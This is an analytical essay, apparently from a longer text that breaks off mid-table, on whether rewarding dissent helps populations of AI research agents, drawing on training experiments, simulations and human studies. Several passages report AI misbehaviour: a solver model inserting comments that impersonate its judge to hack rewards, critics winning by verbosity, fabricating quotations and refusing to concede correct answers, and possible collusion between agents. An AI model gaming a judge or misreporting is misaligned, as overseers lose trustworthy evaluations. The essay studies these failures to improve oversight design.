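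The case for forced spreading therefore depends on how alike the agents are. In this model, the correlation between two searchers' errors is *c*², so the crossover corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. The nine judges that Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39, which would put them below the crossover, while the three forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, at 0.77, would be above it. The comparison is rough, because those models did different tasks and the crossover varies with the number of boxes, the number of searchers and the accuracy of the clues. Across 72 combinations of these settings, the crossover ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 in 52, and in the other 20 private clues stayed ahead at every level of copying tested.

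The number of different first proposals may be a more practical guide. Eight searchers name 6.2 different boxes on average when their clues are independent, but only 1.4 when *c* is 0.95. If eight agents propose only one or two hypotheses before they have communicated, the operator has good reason to assign other hypotheses or to reward agents for spreading out.

Copying also makes it risky to judge a hypothesis by its number of supporters. Suppose *c* is 0.4, and six clues name one box while two name another. The box with two clues is about 1.2 times as likely to hold the prize, because the six matching clues could easily be copies of one wrong source, while the two searchers that agree on the other box probably do so because it is right. This case is unusual, and in Nakajima's calculations the distinction stopped mattering once the group could open three or more boxes. Still, a minority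 hypothesis with independent support can be worth testing first.

### Where the sixteen-box model stops applying

Spreading out stops being an advantage when evidence is plentiful. If the number of searchers and boxes grows while each clue keeps a fixed chance of being right, the right box soon gets far more clues than any other, and even a group that opens only the pooled answer almost always succeeds. If the evidence stays thin as the problem grows, some wrong box gets the most clues by chance, and the pooled answer's success rate falls towards zero. Nakajima therefore recommends the model for areas such as frontier science and the search for new hypotheses, where the right answer has little support at first.

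The model also assumes that all the searchers act once, at the same time, and that opening a wrong box uses no resources. One searcher is enough to find the prize, whereas a research direction may need a team before it produces any result, as in Kitcher's example of the forty chemists. Real agents can change course after the first results, so starting together on the favourite hypothesis does less harm if they learn quickly that a test has failed.

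The most important assumption is that everyone recognises the prize when somebody finds it. Kitcher makes the same assumption about his molecule. In the planned arrangement, eight searchers would return with eight different answers, and an operator who cannot tell which is right would have to choose one. If the operator picks the right answer with probability *g* when it is among the eight, the group's success rate is 0.86 × *g*. The pooled answer requires no such choice and is right 38% of the time, so spreading out is better only if *g* is above about 45%. Choosing at random gives a *g* of 12.5%. Paying for unique discoveries has the same weakness, because the operator must be able to recognise a discovery before paying for it.

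## Rewards for dissent in training and in funding

The rewards for dissent that researchers have built for language models also depend on a judge. Some shape a model during training, and others determine which agents receive compute. A search of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no experiment that compared agents in a research population who were rewarded for holding or working on a minority hypothesis with agents who were not. A company may have run one without publishing it. The closest published work rewards agents for producing varied answers, improving on earlier ones, resisting a false majority or defeating an opponent.

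### Paying for variety among plausible answers

Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, trained small language models to write ten forecasts of what would happen next in a news story. During training, a model wrote several sets of ten for each question. A separate program scored the validity, *q*, of each forecast by how similar it was in meaning to the closest event that happened.

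The reward has three parts. One is the average validity of the set. Another pays for variety within the set:

variety = the average, over all pairs of forecasts, of (1 − similarity of the pair) × √(*q*₁ × *q*₂)

Suppose two forecasts have a similarity of 0.4 and each has a validity of 0.8. The pair contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If one forecast's validity falls to 0.2, the pair contributes 0.24, and a forecast with no validity contributes nothing, however unusual it is.

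The remaining part rewards a set for containing forecasts that have no close match in the model's other sets, again scaled by validity. This part most resembles a dissent reward, because it depends on what the other attempts produced. However, all the attempts come from one model, so the experiment did not involve a population of different agents.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B, with sixteen sets per question, show how much the validity weights matter.

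| Training | Questions with at least one correct forecast | Forecasts that were both valid and distinct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for validity alone | 25.7% | 0.9% |
| Reward for validity and weighted variety | 30.3% | 9.1% |
| The same reward without the validity weights | 19.3% | 17.8% |

Rewarding only validity made the model repeat itself. Adding a weighted reward for variety helped it find more correct forecasts, but rewarding variety without the weights left it worse than before training. This is some of the most direct evidence against a flat bonus for being different. The worst of the four models had the highest count of distinct ideas, so that count can be misleading. The program counted a forecast as valid if it was similar enough to a real event, and a language model checked the correct forecasts separately.

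Even the weighted reward may have favored variety too heavily. When Chang and colleagues dropped either of the two variety rewards, the share of questions with a correct forecast rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, although the share of valid and distinct forecasts fell by about half. With variety rewarded, a single set contained a correct forecast 8.6% of the time, compared with 11.8% after training for validity alone. On a second group of questions, the full reward raised the share with a correct forecast from 32.2% to 35.6% for Qwen but lowered it from 33.3% to 25.6% for another small model, Llama 3.2.

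When a program can check answers exactly, a reward can require them to be correct rather than close to the truth. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model group solutions to the same problem by overall strategy, then give correct solutions more weight when few others share their strategy. Wrong solutions get no extra reward for being rare. Suppose six correct solutions use algebra and one uses geometry. If the weight is one divided by the size of the group, the geometric solution counts six times as much as each algebraic one.

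The designer also has to decide what an answer should differ from. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a bonus for correct solutions that a copy of the model, saved before this stage of training, would have been unlikely to produce. Comparing solutions with the current model instead would make the target change as the model learned. A reward for differing from the current majority has a similar problem, because the majority changes as agents respond to the reward. An operator could instead compare agents' work with a record of their first proposals.

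### Paying critics for improvement

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained critics whose score depended on how much they improved on the answers they read. Three agents first answered a mathematics question, and three critics then read their answers and gave their own. All six came from the same model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Apart from a smaller payment for brevity, a critic's score was

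2 × (1 if the critic is right, 0 if it is wrong) − 2 × (share of the first answers that were right)

If all three first answers are wrong, a critic that finds the right answer scores 2. If all three are right, a critic that repeats their answer scores 0 and one that rejects it scores −2. A critic therefore still scores highest by agreeing when the others are right.

The formula hardly changes what a critic should do, even though it seems to add a special reward for correcting others. A right answer always scores 2 more than a wrong one, so a critic has the same reason to be right as it would under a plain reward for accuracy. In reinforcement learning, subtracting from the reward an amount that the agent cannot influence does not change the average direction of training, although it can make training more or less noisy.

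The results are consistent with this. The trained team answered 41.9% of questions correctly, compared with 39.9% for copies of the original model that followed the same procedure. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 41.1%, a difference of 0.8 points that was not statistically significant. The trained critics corrected the first answers on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the original model and 19.3% for the best of the other models in that role. That rate doesn't account for any right answers that the critics changed to wrong ones. Pulici and colleagues also have not compared their system with a plain vote that uses the same amount of computation.

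Rewarding critics for improvement could matter more if they chose their own questions. Suppose a critic is right 60% of the time. On questions where 90% of the first answers are right, its expected score is 2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.6. Where only 20% are right, its expected score is 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8, so it would do better to look for questions that the others get wrong. Research agents often do choose their own questions, so the same formula might spread them over neglected problems. This experiment could not show that effect because the experimenters assigned the questions.

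### Paying for resistance to a false majority

The training reward that comes closest to paying for a minority answer is in Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They took multiple-choice questions and added invented claims, such as that 90% of people choose a particular option. The invented majority was right half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. A right answer earned 1, with these adjustments:

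- **When the majority was wrong**, the model gained an extra amount, γ₁, for the right answer and lost γ₁ for the majority's answer.
- **When the majority was right**, the model lost an amount, γ₂, for a wrong answer but gained nothing extra for the right one.

Training with this reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 70.1% to 83.3% when the added claim pointed to a wrong answer. The model also became better at resisting kinds of misleading claims that were absent from its training, such as false appeals to research. But on the validation questions, ordinary training on worked examples protected it slightly better against a false majority (72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for training with the reward).

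Wang and colleagues want the model to ignore the majority entirely, but the reward achieves this only if the designer sets γ₁ and γ₂ correctly. Suppose a question has two options and the model has no idea which is right. If it contradicts the majority, it earns 1 + γ₁ half the time and loses γ₂ half the time. If it follows the majority, it earns 1 half the time and loses γ₁ half the time. The average reward is the same for both choices only when γ₂ is twice γ₁. If γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.5, contradicting earns 0.5 on average and following earns 0.25, so the reward trains an uncertain model to oppose the majority.

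A model trained this way might also discard useful evidence from a real majority. Suppose an agent and two peers answer a two-option question, and each is right 70% of the time and errs independently. When both peers disagree with the agent, they are right in 70% of those cases, so the agent should switch if the operator will use its answer alone. If the operator will take a vote instead, each agent should keep its own answer, because copying would count the same evidence twice. Resisting a majority is therefore most useful when agents give their first answers.

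### Paying agents to win a debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for a judge to check unaided. Two agents argue against each other, and each receives more reward when the judge sides with it. They hoped each agent would expose its opponent's errors to win that reward. Unlike in multi-agent debate, an agent that agrees with its opponent lowers its own reward.

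Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. One agent wrote a solution, and a critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker language model read both and voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model learned both roles, and the experimenters used the answer key only to measure the results.

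The critic was meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Without a critic, the writer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key.

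This is good evidence that rewarding critics for opposition can protect a judge, but the critics did not become impartial. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end they rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because the reward overrode the instruction. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, which exploited the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

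When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, critics became less honest and often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply kept the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of debates with the stronger judge. In a separate test, they used the answer key to reward critics for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critics learned to do this only slowly, perhaps because the judge was noisy or hard to persuade.

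The four kinds of training reward differ most in how they treat an agent that agrees with a correct answer.

| Reward | What raises it | Who or what judges | Result of agreeing with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Valid forecasts that differ from one another | Similarity to real events | Payment for validity, but little or none for variety |
| Pulici and colleagues | Being right where earlier answers were wrong | An answer key | A score near zero, which is still the best available |
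| Wang and colleagues | Being right, with a bonus for opposing a false majority | An answer key | The ordinary payment for a right answer |
| Kenton and colleagues, for the critic | Votes against the solution | A weaker language model | Close to nothing if the judge votes correctly |

The debate reward is the only one that works without known answers, so it is the easiest to apply to open research. It is also the only one that gives an agent a reason to attack a claim it can see is correct. An operator could limit this problem by using the other rewards on settled questions during training, and by rewarding critics on open questions only when an experiment confirms their objections.

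### Grants in Research City

Funding can encourage dissent without retraining any model. Research City, the deployment that Asaria and colleagues describe, gives each lead agent, or principal investigator, one of three roles. Mavericks propose risky work with uncertain results, followers extend directions that already look successful, and skeptics propose replications and tests of other groups' claims. Each lead agent also has a risk tolerance, which sets how far it will stray from its laboratory's usual subject. The roles are part of the agents' descriptions, and no agent gets extra compute just for being a maverick.

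When the human in charge opens a call for proposals, each lead agent in the invited laboratories writes a proposal or declines. An agent that declines writes a full document arguing against the work, and the system keeps it on record. Agents can therefore dissent from the research agenda without having to win a grant.

The boldness judge assesses whether a proposal is a risk worth taking. A second automated judge assesses whether the method supports the claim, and a third assesses whether the work is worth its cost. The highest-ranked proposals receive compute. The laboratories have submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens have become projects.

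On average, the method and value judges' scores differed by less than a point on a 100-point scale, but the boldness judge's scores were about twelve points lower. Bold proposals may be scarce, or this judge may be too harsh. Asaria and colleagues suggest rescoring the same proposals with a modified judge to find out. If the system adds the three scores, the low average does not by itself put bold work at a disadvantage, because taking twelve points from every proposal leaves the ranking unchanged. The operator should check how widely the boldness scores vary, because a judge that gives every proposal nearly the same score has almost no influence on which ones win.

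Grants fund work before anyone knows the result, so a laboratory loses no compute if the result is negative. A skeptic can win funding to test a claim whether or not the claim survives, and it never exchanges messages with the agents whose work it checks. The designers have not settled whether the system records a negative result as a success. If it doesn't, a negative result may hurt an agent's reputation, which can influence later grants. Where judges can see agents' reputations, the design adds a lottery among proposals close to the funding line.

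The system has produced some useful disagreement. The first call was for better ways to train language models, and the laboratories chose to study growth, which means building a model from a smaller, already trained one. One early project found a small gain but could not settle whether to count the compute used to train the smaller model. Another laboratory, with no stake in that result, proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and count all the compute. It found an advantage more than twice as large, which is the source of the disputed 30% saving in compute. Other projects reported that widening a model late in training made it unusable, and that two proposed remedies for a demographic bias failed.

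However, the roles did not prevent the society's work from converging on growth early, even though the first call named no technique. Later calls became narrower as the human wrote them in response to the laboratories' papers. A later open call produced work on unrelated topics. Nobody can tell from this one deployment whether the roles, the boldness judge or the grants made the research more varied.

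Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared Research City with a central planner or an unorganised group of agents using the same compute. They also say that the mix of roles and the judges' instructions are initial choices that they have not shown to be the best. They cite an earlier experiment with 16 agents, in which a network with lead agents, review panels and reputation produced more novel and better findings than independent agents with the same budget. That result supports the general design but doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding boldness.

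### Mavericks and followers

The roles of maverick and follower come from a simulation by the philosophers Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Simulated scientists search a landscape in which each location is a research approach and its height represents how significant the approach's findings would be. Some scientists ignore what others have found. Followers favour approaches that others have found fruitful, while mavericks avoid approaches that others have taken.

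Groups of only followers did worse than scientists working alone, while groups of only mavericks did far better. In mixed groups, the mavericks prompted the followers to produce more. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture is ideal in many areas of research.

Later philosophers disputed both the evidence for mavericks and the evidence for mixing. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, points out that the original model actually suggests everyone should explore new approaches, a result she attributes to implausible modelling choices. She distinguishes explorers, who identify fruitful areas, from extractors, who study those areas more fully. In her own model, dividing labour between them does help, with one restriction.

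In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that errors led Weisberg and Muldoon to conclude that dividing the labour helps. Seeking novelty could become a handicap because an agent that avoids whatever others have tried cannot examine a promising approach thoroughly or check that it works.

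These models give only limited support for rewarding dissent. The simulated mavericks follow a fixed rule and are not rewarded for it, so even a favourable result would support assigning that role to some agents, which an operator can do with a prompt, rather than rewarding dissent. The objections are also a reason to test a particular mix of roles before copying it into a research population.

Funding can also reduce variety by driving explorers out. In *Science Utopia*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate researchers who choose topics, submit papers, apply for grants and leave when their money runs out. Explorers moved to distant topics, cautious explorers moved to nearby ones, and exploiters stayed with familiar work.

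| Strategy | Papers accepted | Chance of a high-impact paper | Still active after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 29.8% | 62% | 41% |
| Cautious explorers | 37.2% | 84% | about 53% |
| Exploiters | 39.2% | 81% | about 53% |

Communities with many explorers began with a wider spread of topics, but so many explorers left that communities dominated by cautious explorers were more varied over the full ten years. The difference was small, at 0.156 on a cumulative scale from 0 to 9, or an average of about 0.017 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated researchers submitted existing papers from a database instead of doing new research, so the results concern careers more than discoveries.

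Jin and colleagues built in a funding penalty for straying from one's previous topics but set it to zero in all the reported experiments, so they did not test how funders' attitudes to novelty affect variety. Still, the simulation illustrates a risk for a system like Research City. If agents compete for every grant, explorers could lose their compute after their first failures, and an operator that wants explorers may have to guarantee them some.

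### Favouring neglected problems

A system can also favour neglected work through a simple rule for choosing the next experiment. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes an automated research system that ranks hypotheses by

priority = strength of belief / (number of earlier attempts on the same problem + 1)

If a hypothesis has a belief score of 0.8 and addresses a problem that the system has already tried to solve three times, its priority is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. A hypothesis with a score of 0.3 on an untouched problem has a priority of 0.3 and goes first. The rule still favours the more plausible of two hypotheses on equally neglected problems, and it needs no judgement about who disagrees with whom. However, it counts successful and failed attempts alike, so it can move effort away from a problem on which the system is making progress.

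Pressure for novelty seems to help most when a strict test follows. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests each one statistically. When the researchers removed the instruction to propose something new, the system kept rewording the two or three most obvious patterns and found 40–45% fewer significant hypotheses. The instruction was in a prompt rather than a reward, which is another reason to try a prompt before building a reward scheme.

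### Paying for reproductions

If every research agent pursues new results, there may be no agents left to check them. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a shared public record where agents post their models, settings and scores. When an agent reproduces another's result under the same conditions, both earn a reward, so the original submitter gains by documenting its work clearly. Sole-discoverer credit, by contrast, gives no reward for repeating a discovery.

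An operator would need to set the reward for reproduction carefully. Suppose a new result earns 1, and a successful reproduction earns 0.2 for each party. An agent with a 10% chance of finding something new expects 0.1, while an agent that reproduces a well-documented result with a 90% chance of success expects 0.18. Most agents would then repeat existing work. The operator could avoid this by rewarding only the first one or two reproductions of each result.

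Paying only for successful reproductions would also give agents little reason to report failures, which are often more informative. Research City avoids this problem by funding the test in advance. Oyama and colleagues warn that a submitter and a reproducer might collude, since both gain when a result appears to hold up. They propose adjusting the payments automatically as evidence about agents' behaviour accumulates, but have not yet reported any experiments.

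### Agents with competing incentives

Rewards that make agents prefer different outcomes may also make agreement harder. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested this with a game in which 36 agents had 50 rounds to agree unanimously on red or blue. Each agent would earn £0.20 if the group agreed on that agent's preferred colour, £0.15 if it agreed on the other, and nothing if it failed to agree.

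The extra £0.05 is a weak reason to hold out. If giving in would guarantee agreement, an agent earns more on average by holding out only if it has more than a 75% chance of winning over the whole group. Yet six openly available models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). A newer model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, agreed in 129 of 180 (72%), although it played under fewer conditions. It followed local majorities more readily and told its neighbours more about what other agents were doing. Across all the games, the more often agents went against most of their neighbours, the less often their groups agreed.

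In another version, the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. The openly available models agreed in 26 of 180 games, always on the majority's colour. In similar experiments with people, well-connected minorities have often prevailed.

The payoffs existed only in the prompt, like those in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, so the game does not show how agents would behave after training on them. It also has no right answer, so a minority has no evidence to persuade the others with. But it suggests that giving a few agents a stake in an unpopular answer, even agents in influential positions, is not enough to make the group adopt it.

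## How rewarded dissent goes wrong

A reward for dissent encourages whatever behaviour earns it most easily. Agents can earn it by rewording the majority's view, ignoring evidence, testing unlikely hypotheses until one passes by luck, or claiming views they don't hold. Nobody has published a trial of such a reward among research agents, so the evidence on these failures is indirect. It comes from agents instructed to disagree, experiments with people, simulations and simple probability.

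### New arguments for the same conclusion

Dissent is nominal when agents differ in their wording or supporting arguments but don't challenge the conclusion. Suppose five agents blame a failed training run on the data, and the operator rewards every distinct objection. One agent replies that the data contain duplicates, another that they are in the wrong order, and a third that the labels are wrong. The discussion looks varied, but no agent has questioned whether the data caused the failure.

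The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026). Groups of five copies of one model discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures every cancer, as if it were settled. After four turns, the software gave them an authoritative correction. A group counted as recovered if its later replies contained at least two key words from the correct account and a separate model judged that the group had accepted it. Arman used 31 false claims and ran each condition ten times per claim.

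In some conditions, the software occasionally sent the agents a message that they were agreeing too quickly. Each agent then had to name one distinct flaw, blind spot or counterfactual, and the message included the line "Dissent is mandatory for this turn." The software sent it either at random or when a monitor found that the replies had become too similar. In another condition, the agents had permanent personas, including a defender of mainstream views and a contrarian sceptic.

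| Condition | Groups of gpt-4o-mini that recovered | Groups of gemini-2.5-flash that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Dissent message at random, about once per discussion | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Dissent message when replies became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Permanent personas | 35.8% | Not tested |

Temporary dissent raised gpt-4o-mini's recovery rate by up to 17.7 percentage points, while permanent personas lowered it by 8.1 points. The monitor's advantage over random timing was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither kind of timing helped Gemini.

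Gemini's replies did become more varied after the message. Arman converted the replies to numbers, as Bisht and colleagues did with hypotheses, and measured their similarity with an index equal to one divided by the average squared distance of the five replies from their midpoint. The index fell by 2.16 for gpt-4o-mini and 1.26 for Gemini. These changes are modest. A fall from 14 to 11.84, for example, means the average similarity between two replies drops from about 0.91 to 0.89. Part of the fall might have happened without the message, because the monitor sent it when similarity was unusually high.

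A language model then sorted 160 of the replies that followed a dissent message. In the Gemini groups, 94% kept the false claim and supported it in a new way, and only 2% gave it up. In the gpt-4o-mini groups, 24% kept it and 49% gave it up. When Gemini agents had to find a flaw in the claim that lemons cure cancer, some credited acidity and others alkalinity, but they all concluded that lemons work.

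The 94% figure applies only to groups that had already resisted the correction, because each discussion ended as soon as the group recovered. It also comes from one run per claim, and both models are small and dated by the standards of late 2026, so it is a poor estimate of how often a strong research agent would dissent in name only. The experiment does show that replies can become more varied while the conclusion stays the same, and that a remedy can work for one model and fail for another.

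Arman's agents followed an instruction and received no reward, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to agents trained with a reward. Still, if every reply that named a distinct flaw had earned a bonus, nearly all the bonuses in the tagged Gemini replies would have gone to new defences of a false claim. Rewarding only the agents that gave up the claim would have avoided this, but would have required knowing that the claim was false.

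An operator can detect nominal dissent by recording each reply's conclusion separately from its argument. On an open question, a validity check like the one in Chang and colleagues' reward may be impossible because nobody knows the right answer. The operator can instead ask the dissenter for an experiment in which its hypothesis and the majority's predict different results. In the failed training run, agents that blame duplicates and agents that blame bad labels both predict that clean data will fix the problem, while an agent that blames the learning rate predicts that the run will fail again. If the question is whether the data are at fault, only the learning-rate agent's disagreement with the others is worth rewarding.

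### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Rewarding agents for objecting turns them into something like devil's advocates. The Catholic Church created that office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and many organisations have since copied the idea. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic has the same effect as a sincere one, and describes the work in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

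In the first experiment, people discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low award. The other members' messages were scripted, and one of those members argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original view.

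*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones than any version of devil's advocacy. In one version, everybody knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, so the only difference from sincere dissent was the experimenter's request, which was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

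Other research is more favourable to assigned critics. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, who found that people made better judgements with a devil's advocate than without one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compares devil's advocates with real disagreement in an experiment on 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. Groups whose members preferred different options from the start avoided a one-sided search for information better than groups that used a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less likely to persist with a losing choice when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, but a weak substitute for somebody who really disagrees.

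People may also respond well to an artificial critic. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a website for reporting local problems. Students who received objections from an AI agent reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than students who only reviewed their own work. But students given written instructions for thinking through the same conflicts also reported more reconsideration and made more improvements, so much of the benefit may have come from thinking through the conflicts rather than from having an opponent.

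All these experiments used human listeners. Sincerity may not affect how language models respond to an objection, but they would still have good reason to give a rewarded one less weight. Suppose 20% of claims have a serious flaw. If an unrewarded critic objects to 80% of flawed claims and 10% of sound ones, its objection raises the probability of a flaw from 20% to 67%. If a reward leads it to object to 95% of flawed claims and 70% of sound ones, the critic catches more flaws, but its objection raises the probability only to 25%.

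Sustained work may overcome some of this weakness. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, must spend several days writing the case against it and then defend that case under questioning. Nemeth considers this close to authentic dissent. This is only an anecdote, but it supports rewarding a thorough attempt to prove the majority wrong rather than each objection.

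### When the facts override the role

Models can also abandon a dissenting role when the facts seem to be against it. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which language models assess political statements as a critical, balanced or charitable advocate. The models received a fact-check report for each of 30 English statements and wrote five assessments per role. Another model, Mistral Large, classified which role each assessment fitted.

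Under the original instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to its charitable role in only 10% of assessments. With new instructions to look for the valid core of each statement, it kept to the role in 39%. Under the new instructions, it stayed charitable every time it rated a statement as plausible, about half the time when it rated one as opinion or unverifiable, and never when it rated one as misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the critic, kept to its role in 78% of cases where it rated a statement as misleading, but in none where it rated one as plausible.

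The models were partly following instructions, since the charitable advocate's prompt also contained a rule that fact-checks took priority. Mistral Large kept the charitable role in 67% of its English assessments, but it was also the classifier and may have judged its own writing generously, which would bias the comparison between models.

In many discussions, the operator wants an advocate to drop a bad case. This is a problem for minority hypotheses, which often look wrong on the evidence available at the time. In 1955, a fact-check of the bacterial explanation of ulcers would probably have cited Palmer's study and called the explanation refuted. An agent assigned to defend it might then have joined the majority.

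A reward could keep the agent in its role, as it did for Kenton and colleagues' critics, who rarely conceded by the end of training. But it would remove a useful safeguard against false objections, which is the agent's willingness to concede. A better assignment would ask for a test that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. For example, an agent that thought Palmer was right could still have repeated his study with a different stain.

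### Stubborn agents and lasting camps

An agent that earns more while it disagrees has a reason to discount evidence that would end the disagreement. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *FREE-MAD* that too much resistance to the majority can make models stubborn and reduce accuracy on relatively simple tasks. Their prompt warned agents about malicious peers, ruled out majority opinion as a reason to switch, and required them to keep their own answer unless they could establish that the others were right.

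The prompt made almost no difference on average when the group chose its answer by majority vote after two rounds.

| Question set | Accuracy with ordinary debate | Accuracy with the resistance prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Arithmetic with still larger numbers | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| Logical fallacies | 70.0% | 68.8% |
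| Cryptography | 63.8% | 58.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several steps | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Average | 62.7% | 62.5% |

Each set had only 80 questions, so a five-point difference is four questions. The results also do not confirm the warning about easy tasks, because the prompt helped most on the simpler arithmetic. Cui and colleagues report that weaker models became rigid on the harder mathematics and failed to switch to correct reasoning. Arman's results fit the warning somewhat better, because dissent messages helped mainly with claims that groups rarely corrected on their own and slightly reduced recovery on a few easy claims.

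Resistance can also lead an agent to invent faults. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, a simple cipher decodes to "encrypted word". An agent with the resistance prompt criticised a peer's correct solution and argued that both words should decode to "encrypted". It still chose the right option, but its criticism would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Cui and colleagues got a clearer gain by replacing the final vote with a score for every answer given during the debate. Average accuracy rose to 70.4% with the resistance prompt and 69.2% without it. Each first answer gets 20 points. In the next round, an agent adds 10 points to its answer by keeping it. If it switches, the old answer loses 12.5 points and the new one gets 15.

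Suppose a scoring rule treats a change of mind as a sign that an agent has found an error. Three agents answer A and one answers B, then two of the three switch to B, and B wins by 60 points to 45. If a bonus for never switching had kept those two agents on A, A would have won by 90 to 30, and the scores would not have reflected any error the two had found.

In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2015) added a new kind of agent to Zollman's simulated community. This agent never changes its mind and produces results biased towards the worse method. With it present, the honest agents could no longer settle on the truth.

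The earlier example with two methods helps explain why. Suppose the new method, B, succeeds 40% of the time, while A succeeds 50% of the time. An honest agent that tries B ten times will typically report four successes and six failures, which divides the odds that B is better by 2.25. If a biased agent reports seven successes and three failures, it multiplies those odds by about 5.1, enough to cancel two honest reports. Once the honest agents come to believe that B is worse, they stop testing it. The biased agent then supplies all the new evidence and can persuade them to try B again, so the cycle may never end.

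This danger comes from rewarding an agent when its hypothesis does well, which gives it a reason to select or distort its results. Persistence alone would not create the danger, because a stubborn agent that tests B and reports its real results keeps producing evidence that B is worse. Such agents even helped some of Zollman's groups.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2018) showed in *Scientific Polarization* that lasting camps can form even when every agent reports honestly. Their agents trust evidence less when it comes from someone with different beliefs. In one version, they discount the evidence more as the difference in beliefs, multiplied by a mistrust factor, grows, and they ignore it when the product reaches 1.

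Suppose the mistrust factor is 2, one agent gives B a 0.99 probability of being better, and another gives it 0.4. Multiplying the difference of 0.59 by the mistrust factor gives 1.18, so the second agent ignores the first one's results. It also does not test B itself, because it thinks A is better. If every other supporter of B is equally confident, the second agent will never learn that B works. A dissent reward could make this kind of split more likely, since it pushes agents' positions apart and gives each agent a reason to suspect the others' motives.

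Comparing how much agents' private estimates change after a clear result can reveal stubbornness. In the earlier example, an agent that gives B a 0.6 probability and sees three successes and seven failures should lower its estimate to 0.23. If agents with a stake in B stay near 0.5 while the others fall to 0.23, the reward is probably affecting their judgement. The best remedy is to reward completed tests whatever their results. Publishing the data and code also helps, because agents can then check one another's results without trusting the source.

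### Long shots and false discoveries

Even when agents are honest and open-minded, rewarding them for testing unlikely hypotheses produces more false discoveries. For example, if agents test 1,000 hypotheses that each have a 2% chance of being true, about 20 will be true and 980 false. If the test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, 16 true hypotheses and 49 false ones will pass. Only 16 of the 65 apparent discoveries, about 25%, will be true.

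In general, if *p* is the probability that a hypothesis is true before the test,

share of discoveries that are true = (*p* × power) / (*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × error rate)

With the same test, hypotheses that start with a 30% chance of being true give much more reliable discoveries.

| Hypotheses tested | Pass one test | Share of these that are true | Pass a second, independent test | Share of these that are true |
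|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a 2% chance | 65 | 25% | 15 | 84% |
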